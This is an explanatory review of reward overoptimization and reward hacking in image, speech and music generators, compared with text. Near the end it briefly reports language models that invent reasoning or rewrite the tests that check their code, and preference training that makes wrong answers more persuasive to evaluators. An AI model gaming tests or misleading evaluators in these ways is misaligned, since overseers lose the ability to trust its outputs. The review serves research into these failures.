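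A reward's influence on a weighted sum depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports that, across 50 pictures for one prompt, the standard deviations were 0.09 for ICT, 0.03 for CLIP similarity, 0.007 for HPS and 0.0006 for HP. (ICT and HP are Ba and colleagues' scorers for prompt content and for the picture alone, respectively.) If developers added these raw scores with equal weights, ICT would largely decide the ranking and HP would hardly matter. Dividing each score by its typical standard deviation fixes this.

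It doesn't fix a second problem, which is that some scores are easier to raise than others. The same paper tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on all four rewards with equal weights. The tuned pictures beat the untuned ones 83% of the time on HPS, but only 47% to 52% on the other three. Cutting HPS from a quarter of the total weight to a tenth lowered its win rate only to 80%. Searching for better weights soon takes many runs, since trying five values for each of four rewards would require 625.

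Liang and colleagues handle differences in reward scale inside the training algorithm. Their critic has a separate output for each reward, which learns that reward's scale, and the outputs share the same image features. They turned to multiple rewards because a KL penalty seemed only to delay hacking. Their runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at similar rewards. On GenEval, however, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved image quality at the same score, so the strength or form of the penalty probably matters.

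### Mixing LoRA weights

Instead of adding rewards during training, developers can tune a separate LoRA on each reward and add the results:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\theta_k$$

A reward soup trains a separate LoRA on each reward, then mixes the LoRAs in chosen proportions. Trying new proportions takes no further training. But each LoRA trains without the other rewards to restrain it, so it can learn to exploit its own reward, and mixing then weakens the exploit without removing it. After one small gradient step, training on all the rewards jointly would give the same generator as a reward soup. The results differ after more steps because joint training computes each update for a generator that the other rewards have already changed.

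In the Pareto paper's tests, joint training did slightly better than the soup. With equal proportions, 12.7% of the jointly trained generator's pictures beat the untuned generator's on all four rewards, compared with 11.2% of the soup's. The soup figures are less trustworthy because one result is hard to explain. A mixture of only the ICT and HP LoRAs won 83% of comparisons on HPS, although neither LoRA won more than 57% by itself.

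### Pareto-guided optimal transport

The Pareto paper proposes a cause for reward hacking as well as a remedy. Reward backpropagation often minimizes a loss of the form

$$L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $C$ is a constant that stands for the highest possible reward. The paper points out that the highest score a good picture can get differs between prompts. For some prompts $C$ is therefore too high, and the paper argues that training then pushes the generator past what good pictures can achieve.

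This can't be the cause as stated. $C$ has no gradient, so changing it from 1 to 100 would leave every update the same. A sounder argument is that the loss has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing for a higher score even when only bad pictures can reach one. That would be true even if every prompt had the same limit.

The remedy gives training a stopping point. It uses dominance, where one picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one.

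1. Before training, generate 50 pictures per prompt and keep the scores of those that no other picture dominates. These form the prompt's Pareto frontier.
2. During training, find new pictures that the frontier dominates. Match their scores to the frontier's scores in the way that minimizes the total squared distance, which is the optimal transport step, and train the generator to reduce that distance.
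3. Every 100 steps, have GPT-4o look for signs of hacking. If it finds any, drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Once the remaining rewards seem stable, replace the fixed frontier with better pictures found during training.

In the run the paper describes, GPT-4o removed HPS after step 200 and CLIP after step 600, leaving ICT and HP. In the last stage, the method matches each picture separately to all the pictures that dominate it. If these targets count equally, only one matching is possible, so optimal transport adds only a pull towards their average score at this stage.

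The table gives the percentage of pictures that scored higher than the untuned generator's on each reward, and the percentages that scored higher or lower on all four.

| Method | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Better on all | Worse on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| HPS alone | 50.1 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum, equal weights | 51.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
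| Soup, equal weights | 50.6 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 81.9 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Pareto method | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

The Pareto method did best on the last two measures, though it improved all four scores in only about one picture in six. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the Pareto method to the untuned generator 76% of the time and to a weighted sum 80% of the time, but to training on HP alone only 61%.

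Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping bad rewards. With the fixed frontier alone, 7.4% of pictures improved on all four scores. Adding GPT-4o's checks doubled this to 14.9%, and the last stage brought it to 17.1%. A developer could use such checks with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards.

The paper calls ICT and HP strong rewards because they predicted preferences with about 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS. But that test partly used Ba and colleagues' rule-based rankings, and ICT and HP did much worse on pairs that people had judged. The human ratings are therefore better evidence for the method than this division into strong and weak rewards.

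### Scoring a set of pictures

These combinations all score each picture separately, so none of them stops a generator from repeating one excellent picture. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards sets of pictures for having a low FID.

A case with a single image feature shows how this penalizes sameness. FID then reduces to

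$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures. Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a per-picture reward is $-x^2$, where $x$ is the feature's value. Repeating one picture with $x=0$ earns the best possible average reward, 0, while matching the real pictures earns −1. FID reverses the order, with 1 for the repeated picture and 0 for the matching set.

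FID normally needs about 50,000 pictures, which is too many to generate for each update, so Li and colleagues changed a small part of a fixed set:

1. Generate a reference set of 5,000 pictures.
2. Replace 50 of them with new pictures of the same classes and compute the FID of the whole set against real pictures.
3. Give all 50 new pictures the negative of that FID as their reward, then repeat with other groups of 50 and reinforce the groups that did best.
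4. Rebuild the reference set with the current generator every 10 steps.

Li and colleagues tuned SiT, which generates images from ImageNet's object classes instead of text prompts. After 450 steps, FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. Training on ImageReward raised FID to 34.26, and the images had rainbow patterns and much less variety. They ran that training until the reward stopped rising, so an earlier checkpoint might have looked much better.

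FID was the training reward, so a lower FID doesn't prove that the pictures improved. But the same kind of distance computed with DINOv2 features, which weren't used in training, also fell, from 230.39 to 164.88. Li and colleagues report no human ratings. They found that the gains nearly vanished when they switched from the random sampler used in training to a deterministic one.

A generator can also exploit a score computed on a set of pictures. In the one-feature example, a generator that alternates between two pictures, with feature values of −1 and 1, gets a perfect FID of 0. Real FID uses 2,048 features, so a generator would need far more distinct pictures, but the score still depends only on the features' means and covariances. The 50 pictures also share one reward, so training reinforces a picture of a warped dog if the other 49 are good.

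Text prompts make this harder, since there is no collection of real pictures for every possible prompt. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) applies a reward that scores sets of pictures to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned on GenEval and text rendering. To check for hacking, it compares 64 pictures per prompt with 64 from the untuned generator, and compares methods only at equal task scores. This can detect when pictures for the same prompt look too alike, which a single score over pictures from many prompts partly hides. But the tuned generator's pictures will also differ from the untuned generator's if tuning has corrected mistakes.

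### The generator's own confidence

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, train a generator with GRPO without using an external scorer. Their method, SOLACE, adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a finished latent $x_0$ and measures how accurately the generator predicts that noise. The reward is the negative logarithm of the error, averaged over several noise levels, so halving the error always adds the same amount to the reward.

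With the flow-matching mixture $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, the error in the noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ is

$$\hat\epsilon-\epsilon=\frac{x_0-\hat x_0}{t}$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the finished latent that the generator predicts from the noisy one. SOLACE therefore rewards pictures that the generator can easily predict from a noisy copy. That may go with realism and prompt agreement, because the generator learned from real captioned images.

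SOLACE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text-rendering score from 0.61 to 0.67. Preference scores barely changed, but in a study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people preferred the tuned generator's pictures for both appearance and prompt agreement.

Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to a generator that Flow-GRPO had already tuned on PickScore. GenEval rose from 0.54 to 0.77, well above the untuned generator's score, while PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73. They call the drop slight, but it erased about two thirds of the PickScore gain from the earlier tuning.

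A blank image is the easiest to predict, and SOLACE collapsed into blank or textureless images when Kim and Cho trained on too many denoising steps. They avoided this by training only on the last 60% of the steps. Generating the training images without classifier-free guidance also caused a collapse.

SOLACE's reward can also fail in less obvious ways. It may favour repetition, because a generator that always draws the same wolf can predict it very accurately. A generator that habitually draws six fingers may also predict the sixth with high confidence, and SOLACE has no independent information to correct this error.

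Kim and Cho use the generator being trained to compute confidence, so the scorer changes along with the images it scores. Using the untuned generator as a fixed scorer didn't cause severe overoptimization, but it gave smaller gains, with a GenEval score of 0.69 and no improvement in text rendering.

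## Speech and music

Developers tune speech and music generators with many of the algorithms they use for images, but the scores are different and there is much less evidence of overoptimization. One Korean speech study found that listeners' preference fell steeply while a speech recognizer made fewer errors. Music researchers have mostly used automatic measures to show the effects of heavy tuning.

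### What audio scores measure

The most common reward for text-to-speech comes from a speech recognizer, which transcribes the generated audio. The character error rate (CER) counts the single-character edits needed to turn the transcript into the requested text, relative to the length of that text, as the text-rendering reward for images does. The word error rate does the same with words. Neither measures prosody (the pitch, rhythm and pauses of speech), so a lively reading and a flat one get the same score if their transcripts match.

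Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, added a finer signal, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct text, which is low when the recognizer finds that text likely. Their reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/R_{\text{CER}}+0.4/R_{\text{NLL}}},\qquad R_{\text{CER}}=1-\tanh(3\,\text{CER}),\qquad R_{\text{NLL}}=e^{-\text{NLL}/3}$$

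A sentence with a perfect transcript has $R_{\text{CER}}=1$. If its $R_{\text{NLL}}$ is only 0.5, the total reward is 0.71, and clearer speech can still raise it. This matters because most of the roughly 8,000 generated sentences examined already had a perfect CER reward. But neither term directly rewards natural intonation.

Speaker similarity is the cosine between two vectors that a speaker-recognition network computes, one from the generated speech and one from a reference recording. It measures whether the voices match, but not whether the words are right.

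Other networks predict how listeners would rate a recording. UTMOS and DNSMOS do this for speech, and Meta Audiobox Aesthetics also covers music, with four separate ratings. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) tested the Meta model on simple cases. The model rated silence 6.74 for production quality, slightly higher than a recording of a Mozart piano sonata (6.71), although its enjoyment rating for silence was much lower. Playing the same ten pieces through different sampled pianos moved the average enjoyment rating from 5.35 to 6.60. The model takes in only 10 seconds at a time, so its ratings can't reflect how a piece develops.

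CLAP is the audio counterpart of CLIP and compares a recording with its text prompt. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) found that CLAP scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's ratings of generated music. CLAP is therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether the music sounds good, though it may still be a good measure of whether the music matches the prompt.

### Fewer errors, flatter speech

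*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of overoptimization in speech. The researchers started from Llasa-1B, a language model that produces speech as a series of tokens. They trained it on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls, and then tuned it with GRPO, the group-relative method, on 1.6 million text prompts. The reward combined CER and NLL in nearly the same way as above.

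The evaluation used 50 phrases from real calls. In blind comparisons, 27 people chose which of two recordings had more natural pitch and prosodic flow, and Elo ratings summarize their 596 votes.

| Model | CER (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on recognizer scores | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
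| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

GRPO produced the lowest error rate but also the lowest rating, which was below those of three commercial systems in the same test. On the usual Elo scale, the 396-point gap between the tuned and untuned models means listeners would choose the untuned model about 91% of the time. The tuned voice also varied less in pitch, which supports the explanation that its speech had become monotone.

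This is overoptimization with human judgement as the gold measure. It is less clearly reward hacking, because the lower error rate may reflect a real gain in clarity. Shin and colleagues had listeners rate only the finished model, so the results don't show when during training listeners would have begun to dislike its output.

Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised similarity, but the generator often failed to stop after speaking the text. Shin and colleagues interpret this as partial hacking of the reward. Listeners rated this model above the monotone one, even though its error rate was nearly 43%.

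Direct preference optimization on new human choices, with 200 pairs of recordings per round, was the remedy that worked. Only the model from the second round beat the untuned model, and its lead of 40 points corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. Each of the nine systems was in about 130 comparisons, so this lead could easily be due to chance. The drop after GRPO is much too large to be due to chance.

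### The same reward without the damage

Liu, Hu and colleagues used almost the same reward on CosyVoice2 and got the opposite result. Ten native speakers per language rated 30 samples, and their naturalness ratings rose significantly in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. In English, the average rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5, while the word error rate fell from 2.46% to 2.30%.

A recognizer-based reward therefore doesn't always flatten speech. Liu, Hu and colleagues trained on 4,000 sentences with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, while Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many prompts and mention no KL penalty. The generators also differ. In CosyVoice2, a separate flow-matching model, which GRPO left unchanged, adds the acoustic detail. Llasa's tokens carry that detail themselves, so training may have more opportunity to damage it.

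Liu, Hu and colleagues also tuned Llasa-1B, the model the Korean study started from. Its Chinese error rate fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, but listeners heard no significant improvement in naturalness. The type of generator may therefore matter, but an experiment would need to vary the generator, the penalty and the amount of training separately to show which prevents the damage.

### Gradients from a speech reward

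*Differentiable reward optimization*, or DiffRO, is a form of reward backpropagation for speech. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains a network to predict the text from the generator's speech tokens. The reward is the log-probability of the correct text $Y$ given the tokens $U$:

$$R=\log P_{\text{ASR}}(Y\mid U)$$

Choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so DiffRO replaces it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. The gradient can then pass from the reward into the speech model. DiffRO computes the reward from the tokens, before a decoder turns them into sound, so the reward can't reflect faults that the decoder adds.

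*CosyVoice 3* (2025) combines DiffRO with a KL penalty on the probabilities of every speech token. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists results in which DiffRO lowered the English word error rate of the larger CosyVoice 3 model from 2.21% to 1.45%, while speaker similarity fell from 0.720 to 0.695 on one measure and from 0.789 to 0.784 on another. The losses in similarity are small, and the scores alone can't show whether people would notice them.

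DiffRO can also use other scores, such as emotion and speech quality, according to *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025). In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that a generator learned to exploit a reward from an emotion classifier. It added mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p"), which made the classifier more confident that the speech had the right emotion. Image generators tuned by reward backpropagation can similarly produce over-detailed texture.

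The listening test gives weaker evidence that DiffRO harms naturalness than Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences. DiffRO raised the emotion rating from 3.27 to 3.65 out of 5, while naturalness went from 3.65 ± 0.06 to 3.61 ± 0.13. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same speaker's recordings scored 3.72 ± 0.07 for naturalness. The 95% confidence intervals for DiffRO and fine-tuning overlap, although the paper calls DiffRO's score substantially lower.

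Their remedy, RRPO, makes the classifier harder to exploit in three ways:

- **Softer labels.** The target for an angry recording becomes 92% angry and 2% for each of the four other emotions, which discourages overconfidence.
- **Mixed recordings.** Training overlays part of one recording on another and expects a matching mixture of labels, so that small changes in sound don't flip the answer.
- **Adversarial training.** Training shifts the classifier's internal features in the direction that most increases its error, then teaches it to answer correctly anyway.

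With the new classifier, the emotion rating was 3.78 and naturalness was 3.81 ± 0.09, clearly above the untuned model's. The classifier also became better at recognizing emotion in recordings from other datasets, including English ones. But it was fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled recordings of the target speaker, so the extra data may account for part of the improvement.

### Combining speech rewards

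*FlowTTS-GRPO* reports that tuning on a single score often led to hacking, but gives no figures for those runs. Its reward adds speaker similarity, recognition accuracy and DNSMOS, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.4. As in the image research that combined rewards, the scores had different scales, so each is divided by its standard deviation. A larger weight on DNSMOS made speaker similarity improve more slowly, so the two scores partly conflicted.

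They applied this reward to the flow-matching part of CosyVoice 3. On the Chinese test, speaker similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859 when measured by the network used in training, and from 0.777 to 0.804 when measured by a different one. Nearly all of the gain carried over to the second network, although the two networks may share errors. The character error rate rose slightly, from 1.20% to 1.26%. Ten native speakers per language compared 30 samples and preferred the tuned versions, overall and for the match to the reference voice.

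*M5-TTS* (2026) adds a reward for pauses, one part of prosody that an error rate does not measure, and gives it half the weight of speaker similarity. It penalizes recognition errors only in the part of the recording where they occur, instead of lowering the score of the whole sentence, and uses a KL penalty of 0.01.

A speech generator also controls how long its output lasts, so it can fail in ways that a generator of fixed-size images can't. The method GOAT, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), sometimes produced speech that ended too early, the opposite of the endless recordings in the Korean study. Gradually increasing the pressure towards high rewards and warming up the learning rate before lowering it reduced this problem.

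*DLPO* (2024), an early method for diffusion-based speech, instead tries to keep the generator close to its original training task. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, it subtracts the ordinary denoising loss from the reward:

$$\alpha\,r(x_0,c)-\beta\,\|\tilde\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|$$

Here the second term is the error in the network's noise prediction. A later version, *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), uses UTMOS as the reward $r$ and reports better speech without excessive drift from the base model.

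### MusicRL

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) tuned MusicLM, Google's text-to-music model, on three rewards. The first used MuLan, a model similar to CLAP, to measure how well the music matched the prompt. The second predicted human ratings of sound quality. The third was a preference model trained on 300,000 choices by users, who heard two clips for their prompt and could give one a trophy. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, a 2025 review, still calls this the largest known dataset of its kind.

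The preference model predicted held-out choices only 60% of the time. Members of the research team did no better on 156 pairs, which suggests that musical taste varies too much for any single score to predict well.

Three experienced listeners rated each pair of clips on 101 prompts. Leaving out ties, they preferred the tuned version to the original 83% of the time when it was tuned on automatic rewards for prompt agreement and sound quality, 74% when it was tuned on user preferences, and 87% when it was tuned on the automatic rewards and then on user preferences.

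Cideron and colleagues also saw signs of overoptimization. After 10,000 steps of tuning on sound quality alone, the user-preference score began to fall. Tuning too long on user preferences drastically reduced the MuLan score. They estimated that this took under 2,000 steps, so they listened to samples and stopped early. The listeners rated only the selected checkpoints.

Prompt agreement may have fallen because the preference model seems to have made little use of the prompt. The model was about as accurate when Cideron and colleagues trained it without the prompt. Like an aesthetic predictor for images, such a model does little to reward a generator for producing the requested content. Users compared two clips made for the same prompt, and both may have matched it about equally well, in which case their choices taught the model little about agreement.

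### Variety in later music generators

Jonason and colleagues used GRPO to tune a piano generator to raise the enjoyment scores predicted by Meta Audiobox Aesthetics. After 200 training steps with a KL penalty, the music had more notes, fewer pauses and a wider range of loudness. Fourteen people from a computer science department rated it 1.22 points higher than the original model's music on a scale of 1 to 10. Its predicted enjoyment scores were often higher than those of recordings by professional pianists, which the researchers treat as a limitation of the predictor.

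They then trained for 1,000 steps, with and without the penalty. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became more alike. The researchers averaged 1,000 pieces into a chart of which notes sound when. Averaging varied pieces produces a blur, but the heavily tuned generators produced distinct patterns because many pieces used the same notes at the same moments. This resembles the collapse of image generators tuned on an aesthetic predictor. Listeners didn't rate these versions, so the effect of the lost variety on enjoyment wasn't measured.

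Bai and colleagues compared 20 rewards on a music diffusion model, including the Fréchet audio distance, the audio version of FID. One generator trained on this distance beat the original in 70.5% of comparisons when the features came from the diffusion model's own autoencoder, but in only 1.0% when they came from CLAP. An improvement can therefore depend almost entirely on which network supplies the features, although these percentages don't measure how large the differences were. The approach can still produce better music, since people preferred one generator tuned on reference examples, without human ratings, about 61% of the time.

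Optimizing a reward can change the output without damaging it. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026), the reward checks whether written tunes obey set constraints. Reinforcement learning shortened the average tune from 39.2 bars to 28.7, probably because longer tunes have more places to break a rule. But the tunes in the training collection average 19.9 bars, so the shorter output was closer in length to real music.

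In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) studied a generator that plays chords along with a musician in real time. Rewarding it for harmony with the melody led it to repeat a few simple chords, which fitted the melody but made the accompaniment dull.

Their remedy trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell generated chord sequences from real ones. If $D(y)$ is its estimate of the probability that sequence $y$ is real, the generator receives an extra reward of

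$$R_{\text{adv}}=-\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

The discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest output, so it soon learns to reject a trick that the generator repeats. The harmony reward is still needed because chords could be realistic without fitting the melody. To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, the researchers update it only while the generator is fooling it often enough.

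In simulations and sessions with 12 expert musicians, the method improved variety and harmony compared with reinforcement learning alone, and the musicians felt more in control. Wu, Brade and colleagues found that a KL penalty was not enough to prevent the repetition. Their penalty pulled the generator towards a different model that could see the whole melody in advance, because earlier work had failed to train a good live accompanist with the usual reference model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary KL penalty would protect other music generators.

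## Comparison with language models

The idea of reward overoptimization comes from work on language models, where researchers have measured the rise and fall of the gold reward much more precisely than for images.

### The curve for text

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 labels from a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters.

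With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of the tuned language model from the original one, whose reward is set to zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further training counteracts this rise. The formula fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope would be infinite.

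Moving away from the original model improves the answers at first, but each further step adds less, until the gold reward peaks and starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. The gold reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero when the KL divergence is 55.

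Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues think the gold reward then falls mainly because training produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

The formula also fits results from direct preference optimization and similar methods. The 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted it to how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers, and reports half the error of a quadratic curve.

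Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include the amount of preference data as a variable. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further from the original model brings no additional benefit. Increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the same gold-and-proxy design to judges that write out a verdict.

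### Why images have no such curve yet

No image study appears to have fitted this formula. One obstacle is that, for a diffusion model, researchers can compute only an upper bound on the KL divergence between finished images, as Jena and colleagues note. Using that bound on the horizontal axis would stretch the curve by an unknown amount. For the vertical axis, researchers would also need a gold score at every checkpoint, which is rarely available in image research.

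Best-of-n selection avoids the first problem, because its KL divergence depends only on $n$, the number of images in the pool:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For this method, Gao and colleagues fitted $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$ to text.

Kim and colleagues' TIA2 benchmark has 50 labelled images per prompt, which could give the start of a curve of gold score against KL divergence, with human judgements of prompt agreement as the gold score. The curve would end at a KL divergence of 2.9, compared with about 10 in the longest text experiment, so it might stop before the gold score peaks.

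### Exploits and remedies

Length is a typical exploit in text. If longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy can learn that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues saw tuned models write very long answers where people wanted short ones. Image generators probably exploit saturated colour in the same way.

Length and colour are easy to measure, so developers can try to make the score ignore them. For text, the 2024 study of direct alignment found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse. For images, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation while training its preference model, but still used its separate penalty for reward hacking.

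Flattery, the other familiar way to exploit a reward in text, has no close counterpart in images. A flattering answer depends on what the user believes, whereas a glossy look varies little from user to user. Both text and image generators can lose variety, because the proof that maximizing an average reward favours one repeated output applies to both.

Hong and colleagues argue that text has checkable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, while image rewards are mostly imperfect proxies for human preference. This difference is real but easy to overstate, because a program can also check object counts or lettering in an image. Liang and colleagues saw worse damage with such checkable rewards than with preference models, but *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports only a slight loss of beauty from training on text rendering.

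Checkable rewards also fail in text. Wang and colleagues describe language models that guess the right answer and invent the reasoning, or rewrite the tests meant to check their code. But the check covers more of the user's request in text than in images. A correct answer to a sum is useful even if the working is poor, whereas an image can show the right number of dogs on a blank background and still be a poor picture.

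Studies of text and image generators seem at first to disagree about whether KL penalties reduce overoptimization. In text, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like early stopping. At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. For images, Liu and colleagues found that a penalty prevented most of the damage when runs were compared at the same GenEval score.

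Both results can hold, because one compares runs at equal KL divergence and the other at equal proxy reward. If a penalty raises the proxy reward at a given divergence, it also lets a run reach a given proxy reward at a smaller divergence. Past the peak of the gold curve, a smaller divergence means a higher gold reward. Comparing image quality at equal divergence would show whether the penalty does more for images than it did for text. Gao and colleagues warn that the text result may depend on the training settings.

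Ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization in both fields but don't eliminate it. Aouad and colleagues cite language studies in which combining reward models, or scoring cautiously, helped. Image ensembles often mix scorers trained on different data, which should make their errors more independent. But even scorers as different as Hong and colleagues' preference model and detector both missed warped objects.

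The failures also differ in how easily users can see them. Anyone can spot a third arm in a generated image, but a wrong answer from a language model may take expertise to catch. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which preference training made language models more persuasive, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Lost variety in images is harder to see, because a user who asks for one picture of a wolf cannot tell that other users got nearly the same picture.

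### The argument from continuous outputs

Image generators might be easier to exploit because pixels can change by tiny amounts and words can't. The argument has four premises:

1. A small change to an image is always available, in any of hundreds of thousands of directions. The smallest change to a text replaces a whole token.
2. The gradient of the reward can pass straight into the image. For text, it has to cross a discrete choice of token.
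3. Image scorers have adversarial directions, in which a small change to the image raises the score a lot.
4. People overlook some of these changes, so nothing in their ratings teaches the scorer to punish them.

The size of an image makes the first and third premises work together. If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest gain from a small change is about

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x r\|_1$$

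which adds up the slopes of the score over every value in the image. Suppose each slope is only 0.00001. Changing all 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 image by 0.01 in the helpful direction still adds about 0.08 to the score, roughly as much as Clark and colleagues gained on HPSv2 in 10,000 training steps. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) ties changes in score to this same sum and reduces them by training scorers with smaller slopes.

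Adversarial changes to an image can raise the score that an image quality model gives it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) shows an example in which a small change raises a picture's predicted quality from 3.44 to 9.72. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an earlier attack that found a single noise pattern that raises the score of almost any image. A generator could learn to add such a pattern to everything it makes.

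These attacks target models that rate technical quality, not the preference models PickScore and HPSv2. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) attacks image preference models, but by corrupting their training data. The closest evidence for reward tuning comes from Kim and Sim, who raised held-out scores for three backpropagation methods by flattening the reward.

### Where the argument falls short

The fourth premise creates a problem for the conclusion, because a change people can't see hasn't made the picture worse for them. Invisible changes could explain why a score rises without any improvement, but not why overoptimized images look bad. The argument therefore needs another step, such as small changes building up over thousands of updates until people notice them.

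Janus-Pro generates images as discrete tokens, and Hong and colleagues trained it using only reward scores, without reward gradients. It still learned to hack the reward, which shows that hacking requires neither continuous outputs nor reward gradients. Janus-Pro also has no denoising steps, so the result counts against the explanation in *Explore or Converge?* that hacking comes from repeating one reward across those steps. Continuous outputs could still make the damage worse or cause it to appear sooner.

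Text reward models also have extreme adversarial inputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that a leading reward model would score highly. The search needed only the model's scores. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48, while the gibberish from the two versions of the search averaged 33.64 and 43.78. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so text does not score highly just because it is meaningless.

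This search is the strongest evidence against treating the problem as specific to images, because it crossed a discrete space without gradients and found text that any reader would reject. But the researchers designed it to move away from ordinary language and used no KL penalty. Normal preference training starts from a model that almost never writes such text, so a policy gradient has little chance of finding it. An image generator may reach a slightly oversaturated picture much more easily, because its ordinary samples already vary in colour.

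A latent generator also can't produce every pixel pattern. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a frozen decoder turns 16,384 numbers into the 786,432 values of the image, so the generator can't make most small pixel changes. The decoder may therefore block the faint changes that the argument starts from and leave only visible ones, such as the fur on Clark and colleagues' mouse.

### Rival explanations

Image scorers may be weaker than text scorers. Kim and colleagues found more overoptimization when the reward agreed poorly with human judgments, and larger proxies did better in the text experiments. A shortage of training comparisons is a less likely cause. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 comparisons, over five times as many as Gao and colleagues' main proxies. If Aouad and colleagues' formula carried over to images, that difference would change the achievable gain by only about 7%.

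A stronger scorer doesn't prevent overoptimization. HPSv3 has a 7-billion-parameter backbone and, according to *Arena-T2I Hard*, was trained on about a million human preferences. When *FAIL* (2026) tuned a generator on HPSv3 by reward backpropagation, the HPSv3 score rose while two tests of prompt agreement fell significantly. The text scorer that gave gibberish high scores ranked first on a standard benchmark, so accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how a scorer behaves when a model is trained to maximize its score.

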